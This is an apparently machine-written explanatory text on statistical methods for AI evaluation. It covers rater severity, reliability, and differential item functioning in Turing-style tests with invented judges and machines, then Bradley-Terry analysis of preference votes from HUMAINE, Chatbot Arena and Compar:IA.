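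Ruth calls people human more often than Owen does, but calls Quill human less often, so which of them is more severe depends on the witness. A more complicated formula can describe this, but it can't give each judge a single severity that holds for every witness.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, object that the basic model assumes all judges are equally consistent, which may be unrealistic. Their version multiplies the difference between witness and judge by a discrimination value, which is higher for judges who separate witnesses more sharply. Ruth's gap between people and Quill is seven times Owen's, so her discrimination would be about seven times his. The model also lets a judge be harsher on particular witnesses, and lets a verdict depend on the previous witness. This dependence could matter in a Turing test, where a judge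 who has just talked to ELIZA may find the next machine very convincing.

The flexible approach seems more suitable for most Turing tests. The strict approach can lead a tester to retrain or remove judges who don't fit, which is reasonable for examiners, whose job is to apply a common standard. But in a deception test, removing Owen would make the forum's members look better at spotting machines than they are.

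Flexible models need more data because they estimate several values for each judge. Even simpler models may be poorly suited to AI tests. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which researchers developed this family of models. A Turing test may have hundreds of judges but only four or five machines, while a school exam has many candidates and few examiners.

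A judge can have high discrimination without high sensitivity. Judges who consistently mistake GPT-4.5 for the human separate it sharply from real people, so a flexible model fitted without the correct answers would give them a high discrimination value even though they are wrong.

### How many judges a test needs

Generalizability theory divides the variance in scores into parts that come from different sources. Suppose the same judges rate every witness's humanlikeness from 1 to 7. In a pilot, true differences between witnesses have a variance of 0.50. Everything that makes judges disagree about the order of the witnesses, including chance, has a variance of 2.0. Averaging over n judges divides the second part by n:

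reliability = 0.50 / (0.50 + 2.0/n)

With one judge, the reliability is 0.20. With 8 judges it is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67, and with 36 it is 0.50 / 0.556 = 0.90. Each further gain takes more judges, and reaching 0.95 would require 76.

Differences in severity don't appear in this formula because a severe judge who rates every witness lowers all their scores equally. They count as error if witnesses meet different judges, or if the operator compares an average with a fixed pass mark. In either case, a severity variance of 0.50 would reduce the reliability with 8 judges from 0.67 to 0.62.

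Reliability also depends on which witnesses take part. Adding ELIZA and a few other crude chatbots might raise the variance between witnesses from 0.50 to 1.50, and the reliability with 8 judges from 0.67 to 0.86, without making the judges any better at telling a good machine from a person. An operator who cares about that distinction should calculate reliability without the crude chatbots.

Even at a reliability of 0.90, with 36 judges, two witnesses' average scores would have to differ by about 0.65 points on the 7-point scale before the operator could be confident that the difference was real. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of speech systems in Indian languages, similarly reports that the ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters, depending on the number of systems, but that small differences between neighbouring systems were still uncertain.

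The reliability of a single rater's score varies widely between studies. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on creative drawing, cites earlier data in which two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing had a correlation of 0.39. At that level, eight raters give a reliability of 0.84. *PainterBench* ran a pilot with 30 drawings and chose 12 raters, enough for a reliability of 0.75 even if the true correlation was at the low end of the pilot's margin of error. Planning for the low end is sensible because a small pilot can easily overestimate how consistent raters are.

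In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and the reliability of a single rater was only 0.27. By the same formula, it would take 25 such experts to reach 0.90. But these experts disagreed systematically, because they had different views of what an AI system should do for a patient. Averaging more experts' ratings would give a stable number that might represent nobody's view. Reporting the different views separately would be more useful.

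A tester who uses transcripts must also choose between more judges and more conversations. Eckes summarises simulations in which adding tasks made candidates' scores much more accurate, while adding ratings of each response hardly helped. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) instead recommends more ratings per item as an efficient way to get significant results when comparing AI systems. That study used data on toxicity and safety, where people often disagree about the same text, so extra raters probably helped more. Testers can find out which applies to them by running a pilot in which several judges read several conversations with each witness. The choice hardly arises in live tests, because every new judge also adds a new conversation.

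### Judges from more than one culture

All these calculations assume that the judges come from the population the tester wants to describe. Suppose some machines seem more human in one culture than in another, and that this adds a variance of 0.15. Adding judges from the same culture doesn't reduce it. With only one culture, reliability can't exceed

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15) = 0.77

however many judges that culture supplies. The operator has to divide the 0.15 by the number of cultures and the 2.0 by the total number of judges:

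| Cultures | Judges from each | Total judges | Reliability across cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 12 | 72 | 0.90 |

Twelve judges from four cultures are as good as 36 from one culture. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, found the same pattern in simulated data on AI judges, where varying the judges helped more than repeating the same one. Asking one model the same question five times raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each reached 0.88.

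The cap doesn't apply if the operator wants to know only how Quill does in Dublin, because the way it strikes people there is part of the answer and not an error. The 0.15 then counts as a real difference between witnesses, and 36 judges from Dublin give a reliability of 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.056) = 0.92. The same verdicts are therefore much more reliable as evidence for a deception claim about Dublin than as evidence that Quill is humanlike in general.

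It is hard to find out whether the variance is really 0.15. Kishore's simulation included three AI models, and the estimate of how much they differed in average severity had a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. An operator with judges in only two cities would have a similar problem. Until there are results from more places, it is safer to report Dublin and Singapore separately than to calculate a worldwide reliability.

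## Testing whether groups of judges treat particular witnesses differently

Quill may get different results in Dublin and Singapore because one city's judges are more trusting of everyone, or because judges in the two cities respond differently to Quill in particular. Exam boards have a similar problem with exam questions, and they use differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to separate the two explanations. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, this kind of analysis shows a clear general difference between students and Prolific workers, but no good evidence that the two pools treated any particular machine differently.

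### DIF in an exam

Suppose students in India and Canada take the same maths exam, and one question involves cricket scores. If the Canadians do worse on it only because they are worse at maths, they should do worse on the other questions too. Psychometricians call this general difference "impact". To check the cricket question, a tester compares Indian and Canadian students with the same total score. If 70% of the Indians who scored 20 out of 30 got the cricket question right, but only 50% of the Canadians who scored 20 did, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF).

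In *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the methods, Wallin and Huang (2026) stress that groups can have different average scores even if no question shows DIF, and the same average even if many questions do, because the differences can cancel out.

The analysis depends on the rest of the exam. If every question were about cricket, the Canadians' unfamiliarity with the game would lower their total scores and look like weakness in maths, and no single question would stand out.

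### Putting witnesses in the place of questions

| | Exam | Test with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Student | Judge |
| Item | Exam question | Witness, question to the witness, or rating criterion |
| Groups | For example, two countries | For example, two judge pools |
| What the tester matches on | Total score | The judge's verdicts on other witnesses |

The last row is the hardest to translate. An exam's total score measures the ability being tested. The nearest equivalent in a two-party test is how often a judge answers "human", but that number depends on both sensitivity and leaning. Ruth and Owen, two of the invented judges, have the same total, although only Ruth is good at telling people from machines.

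Suppose all the judges in Dublin were like Ruth and all those in Singapore were like Owen. Among judges with the same total, the odds of a "human" verdict on Quill would still be 3.3 times as high in Singapore, which exam boards would class as large DIF. But Singapore's judges would be just as bad at spotting other machines, so the difference would not be specific to Quill. More generally, Wallin and Huang explain that if people differ in several relevant ways and the tester matches them on only one, DIF can appear in items that work identically for both groups.

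The tester can avoid this by matching judges on how often they call real people human and how often they call other machines human. In a three-party test, a judge's general tendency to answer "human" or "machine" has no effect, so the tester only needs to match judges on their accuracy against other machines.

Live conversation also makes differential item functioning (DIF) harder to interpret, because judges don't all see the same material. Students taking an exam answer the same questions, but a judge in Dublin may ask a witness about buses while a judge in Singapore asks it about food. DIF may then come from the judges' questions as much as from their verdicts. Having all judges read the same transcripts removes this difference. It also makes it easier to collect enough verdicts for matching, which is hard when a Turing test often has only four or five machines, while an exam may have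 30 questions.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The most common method comes from medical statistics and takes its name from Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel. Suppose 200 judges in each city read the same 21 transcripts, one of them a conversation with Quill. To keep the example simple, assume that judges in both cities are equally good at telling people from machines, so the operator needs to match them only on leaning. The operator sorts them by their verdicts on the other 20 transcripts and counts the "human" verdicts on Quill at each level:

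| Verdicts on the other 20 transcripts | Singapore: "human" verdicts on Quill | Dublin: "human" verdicts on Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "machine" | 14 of 40 (35%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Mixed | 34 of 60 (57%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Mostly "human" | 75 of 100 (75%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All judges | 123 of 200 (62%) | 68 of 200 (34%) |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the three levels:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

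At each level, A and B are the numbers of Singapore judges who answered "human" and "machine", C and D are the same numbers for Dublin, and N is the total number of judges. Here

α = (8.0 + 10.2 + 8.6) / (3.7 + 5.2 + 4.3) ≈ 2.03

Without matching, the odds ratio would be 3.1, partly because Singapore has more judges who readily answer "human". Among judges who are similarly inclined to give that answer, the odds of a "human" verdict on Quill are still twice as high in Singapore as in Dublin.

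Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts α to another scale:

D = −2.35 × ln(α)

For Quill, D is −1.66. The minus sign means that the item favours the reference group, the one whose counts are A and B. As Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, explain, ETS then sorts items into three categories:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | D is smaller than 1 in size, or not significantly different from 0 |
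| B, intermediate | D is at least 1 in size and significantly different from 0, but doesn't meet the rule for C |
| C, large | D is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 in size |

A D of 1 corresponds to 0.43 logits and a D of 1.5 to 0.64. Quill's D is above 1.5 in size, but its standard error is 0.53, so it isn't significantly greater than 1 and falls into category B. With about 700 judges instead of 400, the same estimate would fall into category C. In *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, Zwick (2012) found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. A tester should therefore report D and its standard error as well as the category.

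### When the gap depends on the judge

The Mantel-Haenszel method gives one odds ratio, α, for all levels, so it can miss a gap between groups that changes direction from one level to another. Suppose 20% of suspicious judges in Dublin and 40% in Singapore call Quill human, while 80% of trusting judges in Dublin and 60% in Singapore do. If all four sets of judges are the same size, α is 1 and Quill appears to have no DIF.

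Logistic regression can detect this pattern:

logit(probability of "human") = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

The score is the judge's number of "human" verdicts on the other transcripts, and the group is 0 for Dublin and 1 for Singapore. If b₃ is 0 and b₂ is not, the gap between the cities is the same number of logits for every judge, and psychometricians call this uniform DIF. If b₃ is not 0, the gap depends on the judge's score, and the DIF is non-uniform.

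With enough verdicts from each judge, the tester can instead add a term to the many-facet Rasch model, which already estimates each judge's severity:

logit(probability of "human") = humanlikeness − severity + group-by-witness term

The new term is positive if a group finds a particular witness more human than the severity of the group's judges predicts, as it would be for Quill in Singapore. The tester has to choose the zero point, for example by making each group's terms average 0 across witnesses.

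All these methods need groups that somebody has recorded, and those may not be the groups that matter. In the Finnish test, judges who took colloquial language as a sign of a person were nearly always wrong, but asking about their age or education would not have identified them. Wallin and Huang review models that infer hidden groups from the responses alone. These models need many responses from each person and can't show what a group's members have in common. Most Turing tests collect too few verdicts per judge to use these models, so asking judges for their reasons is more practical.

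### Students and Prolific workers

None of the Turing-style tests described above includes a DIF analysis, but Jones and Bergen published counts for each machine and pool that are enough for a rough one. The gap between the pools varies by machine, for example 6 points for GPT-4.5 with a persona and 19 for LLaMA. A DIF analysis can help show whether this means the students were especially good at spotting LLaMA.

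Four games per judge are too few for matching individual judges. But judges in both pools met nearly the same mix of machines, so it makes sense to compare the pools one machine at a time. The Mantel-Haenszel formula can then combine the six machines as it combined the three levels of judges in the Quill example. α now measures the general gap between the pools, and any DIF appears as a particular machine's departure from that gap.

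The resulting α is 1.85, so a machine's odds of winning were 1.85 times as high with Prolific workers as with students. In logits, the general gap is 0.62, with a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.89. A machine that wins half its games with students would win about 65% with Prolific workers.

| Machine | Gap between Prolific and students, in logits | Standard error | Difference from the general gap |
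|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, minimal instructions | 0.91 | 0.39 | +0.29 |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 0.79 | 0.26 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 0.64 | 0.36 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 0.53 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| ELIZA | 0.52 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.30 |

Every machine did better on Prolific than among students, and no machine's gap differs from the general gap by much more than its standard error. A test of whether the six gaps differ from each other by more than chance gives p = 0.82. If every machine had exactly the general gap, GPT-4.5's win rate of 69% among students would correspond to 81% on Prolific, where it won 76%. LLaMA's 45% would correspond to 61%, and it won 65%.

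So most of the difference between the pools is general. There is no good evidence of DIF for any particular machine, but the data can't rule it out. With the persona, LLaMA's gap is 0.48 logits larger than GPT-4.5's (95% interval −0.28 to 1.23). The students' advantage at spotting LLaMA may have been no larger than their advantage at spotting GPT-4.5, or it may have been much larger.

These calculations treat each game as independent, although most judges gave four verdicts. A skilled judge affects the results for several machines, so the interval for the general gap should be somewhat wider. The comparison between LLaMA and GPT-4.5 is probably a little more precise than it looks, because most judges assessed both and their general skill largely cancels out. Jones and Bergen have published the data from individual games, so another researcher could fit a model that accounts for each judge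 giving several verdicts.

The machines also differed slightly between the two pools. Jones and Bergen gave them information that the human participants would share, such as the current psychology courses for the student test and the payment for the Prolific test. If the course list helped LLaMA more than GPT-4.5, it could have created or hidden DIF. The human witnesses differed too, which could account for part of the general gap.

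### Choosing an anchor

The last column of the table depends on treating the general gap as the zero point. A tester could instead choose an anchor, an item that they assume works the same way for both groups, and measure the others from there:

| Machine | Zero at the general gap | Zero at ELIZA | Zero at GPT-4.5 with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, minimal instructions | +0.29 | +0.39 | +0.59 |
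| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.48 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.21 |
| ELIZA | −0.10 | 0 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |

All three columns fit the verdicts equally well. With ELIZA as the anchor, GPT-4o seems to have no DIF and the two versions of LLaMA have more than before. With GPT-4.5 as the anchor, every other machine seems to do unexpectedly well on Prolific. Only the differences between machines stay the same. LLaMA with the persona is 0.48 above GPT-4.5 with the persona in every column, but we can't tell from the verdicts which of the two has the DIF.

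In Wallin and Huang's example of a bad anchor, three of five exam questions have no DIF, and the other two are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for one group. If the tester uses the 0.8-logit question as the anchor, it appears to have no DIF, and the three questions that really have none each appear 0.8 logits harder for that group. The group's ability also appears 0.8 logits higher than it is, and the tester couldn't detect the mistake from the responses.

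To choose an anchor, a tester therefore needs a reason that doesn't come from the same verdicts. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) uses both a question's content and a statistical rule to choose the anchor. With that anchor, only three of the other questions differed substantially between two groups of students.

There is a good argument for using ELIZA as the anchor in Jones and Bergen's test, because it follows fixed rules and was the only machine whose instructions couldn't vary between the pools. But it is a noisy anchor, because it played only 133 games and lost most of them. With ELIZA as the anchor, LLaMA with the persona has a DIF of 0.27 with a standard error of 0.50, which gives almost no information. ELIZA may not be neutral either, since one pool could contain more people who recognise a 1960s chatbot.

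Another approach assumes that most items have little or no DIF and estimates the zero point from the data. In the simplest version, the tester uses the median gap, which a few unusual items barely affect. For the six machines it is about 0.59, close to the general gap of 0.62. But the assumption fails if most items favour the same group. If five of the six machines in a test claimed to be from Dublin, Singapore judges' ignorance of the city would help all five, and a tester using the median would mistake that advantage for general trust. The sixth machine would then seem to do unexpectedly badly in Singapore.

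Many testers refine the matching score by removing items that show DIF and running the analysis again. Zwick found that this helps when most of the DIF favours one group, but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between groups. She recommends refinement if the tester doesn't know which pattern to expect. With only six machines, removing even one or two leaves very little to match on, so it's better to include some witnesses, such as people from several places, as anchors from the start.

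### Small samples and many comparisons

Testing for DIF takes far more data than testing for a general gap, because it compares two differences. To find out whether the gap between two pools is larger for one machine than for another, the number of games needed for each machine in each pool is about

n = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The formula assumes win rates near 50%, and δ is the difference between the two gaps, measured in logits. For a δ of 0.5, n is about 500, or 2,000 games in total. Jones and Bergen had 107 to 147 games in each combination for the machines with a persona, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 logits or more. Maeda and Lu likewise write that exam boards need at least hundreds of students per group for each question, and possibly thousands.

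Very large samples cause the opposite problem by making trivial differences statistically significant. A tester should decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* refers to a common rule that DIF should be at least half a logit to matter, which is close to the ETS limits.

A tester with six machines who splits judges by age, gender, education and AI experience makes 24 comparisons. If these are independent and no DIF exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* points out that when only about 5% of an exam's questions show DIF, many of those findings could be false alarms.

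The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of comparisons. With 24 comparisons, the limit is 0.0021 for the smallest p-value, 0.0042 for the second smallest, and so on. The tester finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant.

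### A physics test on two continents

*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (Naylor, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg in South Africa. The Force Concept Inventory is a test of 30 multiple-choice questions about force and motion. Naylor and colleagues used a model that estimates which of three skills, such as reading graphs, each student has, instead of matching students on total scores.

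After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 28 of the 30 questions showed significant differential item functioning (DIF), including one that 20% of the American and 17% of the South African students got right. Naylor and colleagues classed the DIF as high for 14 questions. On question 24, 63% of the Americans and 8% of the South Africans were right, but on question 17, about the forces on a lift, 56% of the South Africans and 14% of the Americans were right.

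The count of 14 is misleading, however, because the measure of size compares raw success rates and so includes the general gap. Averaged over all 30 questions, the Americans were right 37% of the time and the South Africans 26%. Eleven of the 14 questions favoured the Americans. Subtracting the average gap on the same scale leaves about nine large differences, five of which favour the South Africans. This correction is rough, but it shows that a general gap can easily be mistaken for DIF.

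Naylor and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect how students in the two countries reason about physics. They got the same classifications with a slightly different list of the skills that each question requires. An error in the list is therefore less likely to be the cause, but this doesn't rule out differences in teaching, language or data handling. A success rate of 8% is well below the 20% expected from guessing on a question with five options. Either most of the Johannesburg students shared a specific wrong idea or something went wrong with the scoring, and the DIF statistic would look the same in both cases.

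### Who rates hate speech, and whom it targets

Sachdeva and Boudol took their human ratings from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which is large enough to study how particular groups of judges treat particular material. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. This difference between raters depends on the comment, so adjusting for each rater's overall severity wouldn't remove it.

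Sachdeva and Boudol later looked for similar patterns in nine language models. They fixed the comments' scores at values estimated from the human ratings and gave each model a separate term for each of 14 targeted groups. Eighty-two of these 126 terms were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected from each model's general severity, while most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected.

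The human ratings are the anchor, so the results show how the models differ from people but not which is right. If the human raters underestimated hatred of Muslims, a model that recognised it correctly would show the same DIF as one that exaggerated it.

The rating criteria can have DIF too. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models were generally less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence, but more likely to rate it as hate speech overall. Their reading of individual comments suggests that the models apply the severe criteria more literally than people do. A form that asks judges to rate a witness's warmth, spelling and humanlikeness could have a similar problem if two groups understand "humanlike" differently.

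*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that people's age and personality were related to how they used the individual criteria on a form for rating hate speech. The study tested for strict invariance, which also requires the groups' ratings to be equally noisy, so some of the differences may mean only that one group rated less consistently, not that it understood the criteria differently.

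### Why DIF is not the same as bias

A question can show DIF because it is unfair, or because it measures something relevant that one group knows better. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 school exam questions in English and maths. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to topics the exams were supposed to cover. If one group is better at one topic than at the rest of the subject, questions on that topic will show DIF, and removing them would make the exam worse.

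DIF can appear when groups of judges differ in relevant knowledge or in how often they make a particular mistake. Judges in Dublin are using relevant knowledge if they call Quill human less often because it can't name the bus to the campus. But calling a person a machine because she writes in a textbook style is a mistake, and it could harm people who learned the language at school.

For hate speech, it's hard to say which raters are right, because there is no answer key. People may recognise insults against their own group that others miss, or they may be quicker to take offence. In a Turing test, the operator knows who is human and can use this to interpret DIF. Judges in Dublin and Singapore should both read transcripts with real students from Dublin as well as with Quill. If the Dublin judges call Quill human less often than the Singapore judges do, but call the real students human at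 least as often, they are better at telling the two apart. If they call both human less often, they may be suspicious of anyone who claims to be from Dublin.

The operator shouldn't use Quill as an anchor when comparing the severity of the two groups, whatever the cause of the DIF. But the verdicts on Quill still belong in the results, because removing Dublin's verdicts as biased would discard the best evidence against the claim that Quill is humanlike in general.

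## Reading votes on which AI answer is better

The forum's operator can interpret a gap between Dublin and Singapore because they know which transcripts came from real students. Votes on which of two AI answers is better have no known correct choice to check against. If Marta prefers one answer and Idris the other, a tester can't count either vote as a mistake, and so can't calculate d′. A tester can still catch some careless voters by showing the same pair twice, or by including a pair in which one answer ignores the question. But someone who passes those checks and still disagrees with everyone else may want something different from an AI system.

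Two groups can produce different rankings that are each correct for the people who voted. A vote is better evidence of preference than of quality, since people can like an answer that contains a mistake.

### Scores, ties and groups

The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model one score. If a and b are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equivalently, the logit of A's chance of winning is a − b. The scores matter more than the ranks. For example, in *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals compared campaign ideas from 16 models. The best and worst models' scores were only about 0.45 apart, so the best would beat the worst in 61% of votes.

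A judge's severity cancels out of a comparison, because both answers face the same judge. Differences in taste don't. Suppose the forum's members vote on answers from Quill, Wren and a third invented machine, Finch, and half the votes on each pair come from long-standing members and half from new ones:

| Share of votes | Long-standing members | New members | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch over Quill | 40% | 83% | 62% |
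| Finch over Wren | 83% | 40% | 62% |
| Quill over Wren | 88% | 12% | 50% |

Long-standing members rank Quill first, Finch second and Wren last, and new members rank them in the opposite order. The pooled ranking puts Finch first and the other two level, which matches neither group's ranking. The Bradley-Terry model still fits the pooled votes perfectly, so the operator couldn't discover the problem by checking the fit. The pooled ranking also depends on the mix of voters. If nine in ten were new members, Wren would come first.

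The remedy is to add a group term, as in the many-facet Rasch model:

score for a group = overall score + group adjustment

Here Quill's overall score is −0.2, with an adjustment of +1.0 for long-standing members and −1.0 for new ones. Wren has the same overall score and the opposite adjustments. Finch's score is 0.4 with both groups, so its adjustments are 0.

Many votes also allow ties. An extension by the statistician Roger Davidson handles them with one more number, ν (nu), which is higher when voters call ties more readily:

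P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

Here η (eta) is A's advantage over B, and Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. If η and ν are both 0.5, A wins 60% of votes, B wins 22% and 18% are ties. Among votes that pick a winner, the odds in favour of A are e^(2η), so one unit of η equals two logits.

### Age, ethnicity and politics in HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) combined ties and group terms in a project called HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, which went to two anonymous models at once. The participant then chose the better model or a tie, overall and on four qualities, such as communication style.

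In their model, A's advantage over B for a particular voter is

η = (difference in overall scores) + (difference in group adjustments) / √3

An AI model's group adjustment is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age group, ethnic group and political affiliation, divided by √3. The division keeps the total on about the same scale as a single adjustment.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Newer models have since replaced it, so how the ranking changed between groups is more interesting than the ranking itself. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second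 to tenth.

Some of this movement in rank must be chance. Petrova and colleagues don't report how far ranks would shift if every group had the same taste, and they found many lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable. Each of their 22 demographic groups made 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, an average of about 130 to 190 per model, so a model's raw win rate within one group could easily be off by 8 points. Chance might explain much of the movement by ethnicity and politics, but it is unlikely to explain why age moved the ranks about twice as much, because the groups were of similar size on all three measures.

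The age difference could still come from the questions rather than from taste. Participants picked their own topics, and if older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, a model that is better at health questions would do better with older people. Comparing age groups on the same questions would separate the two explanations.

Participants aged 55 and over also voted for a tie more often than the youngest group (12.5% against 9.7%), so each older voter would count slightly less in a ranking that drops ties. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of all votes were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner, which leaves about a third of the votes to rank models on this quality. Ordinary conversations may rarely give people a reason to think one model is safer than another.

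All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants like these and would benefit if more developers wanted demographically balanced samples. That is a reason to check the results, which readers can do using the published dataset.

### Weighting to the census

Petrova and colleagues deliberately recruited similar numbers from each demographic group, so small groups made up a larger share of the voters than of the population. They corrected for this by weighting each group's adjustments by its share of the population, a method called post-stratification.

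The forum's operator could do the same. Half the votes came from new members, but suppose they make up 70% of the forum. Then

Quill: −0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × (−1.0) = −0.6

Wren: −0.2 + 0.3 × (−1.0) + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.2

Finch stays at 0.4 and remains first, but Wren is now clearly ahead of Quill.

Weighting doesn't make volunteers typical of their groups. A 70-year-old who does paid online studies, for instance, probably uses computers more than most people that age. The weights also need a reliable source. Neither country's census asks about party support, for example, so political weights have to come from elsewhere.

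A weighted result shows which model would win most votes if everyone in both countries voted. It is still an average, so it can hide a split between groups just as an unweighted one can.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Weighting can't help if the voters change, as they did on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the period.

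They explain this with a threshold model. Each voter perceives the quality of both answers and has a minimum threshold, r. If the better answer falls below r, the voter rejects both, and otherwise picks the better one. For example, if two voters perceive the answers' qualities as 5 and 6, the voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second answer and the voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though they agree about which is better.

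In this model, more rejections could mean that voters raised their thresholds or that they examined answers more closely and noticed more faults. Chen and colleagues call both changes becoming pickier. But people might also have asked harder questions, different people might have joined, or companies might have changed how they ran the models. To test these explanations, they repeated the analysis on narrower sets of votes:

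| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same pair, 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Same pair, easy English questions only | 1.30 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| First votes of people who joined at different times | 1.25 |

The rise within individual voters is the best evidence that a change in who voted isn't the whole explanation, though the site identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Later newcomers were also harsher, so people seem to have raised their standards partly through experience elsewhere. Harder questions can't be ruled out as a cause, because the data didn't include the text of the questions, but controlling for their language, difficulty and length lowered the estimate only from 1.71 to 1.57.

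The ranking was much more stable than the rate of rejections. In 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model of a pair had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for its total change over those seven months was −1.9 to 1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points. This stability applies only to 2024, because the stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models.

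The share of votes that reject both answers can stay nearly flat while models improve, so an operator who tracked only that rate could easily miss the progress. Across the whole site, the rate was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, but an average model from the end of that period would have scored about 78% against one from the beginning, with ties counting as half a win.

Chen and colleagues also tested a correction that uses other unchanged models as a reference. Suppose rejections in Quill's comparisons rise by 10 points, while rejections for pairs of unchanged models rise by 8 over the same months. The remaining 2 points are specific to Quill. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average apparent decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly changes in pairs that didn't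 include the model being measured reduced that average to 0.19.

The rise appeared in each of the seven most common languages, ranging from 1.52 to 3.75 points a month. If standards rise at different speeds in different languages, a single set of reference votes can't correct for all of them. A tester who compares rejection rates between countries should therefore have people in each country judge the reference pairs in their own language and during the same period. The uncorrected rate is also worth keeping because it better measures whether people are satisfied now.

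### Does style mislead voters or help them?

People may vote for an answer because of how it looks. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a public comparison site run by the French government. They extended the Bradley-Terry model with differences in style:

logit(probability that A wins) = A's score − B's score + Σ (style effect × difference in style)

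The sum covers features such as bold text, lists, length and variety of vocabulary. When the analysis included only formatting, a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning. When it also included length and language, the figure was 11%, equivalent to a 52.6% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. More varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds, or a 53.9% chance. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the separate estimates are less certain than they look.

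Even small effects can change a crowded ranking. Adjusting for all the style features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Compar:IA's public ranking has its own style adjustment. In July 2026, switching it on moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Whether the adjusted ranking is better depends on why people vote for formatted answers. If bold text makes a poor answer look authoritative, the preference is a bias that developers can exploit without improving their models. If bold text helps readers find the important part, it improves the answer, and the adjustment penalises models for writing clearly. Length raises the same question, because a longer answer may be padded or more complete.

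Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that measure abilities such as maths and coding. If style were mainly a bias, adjusting the ranking for formatting should have made it match the benchmarks better. The adjusted ranking matched all seven slightly worse, though the differences were small enough to be chance. With the broadest benchmark, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after the adjustment. So there is no evidence that the adjustment brings the ranking closer to ability. Even a clear result would have settled only part of the dispute, because a maths benchmark doesn't measure how easy an explanation is to read.

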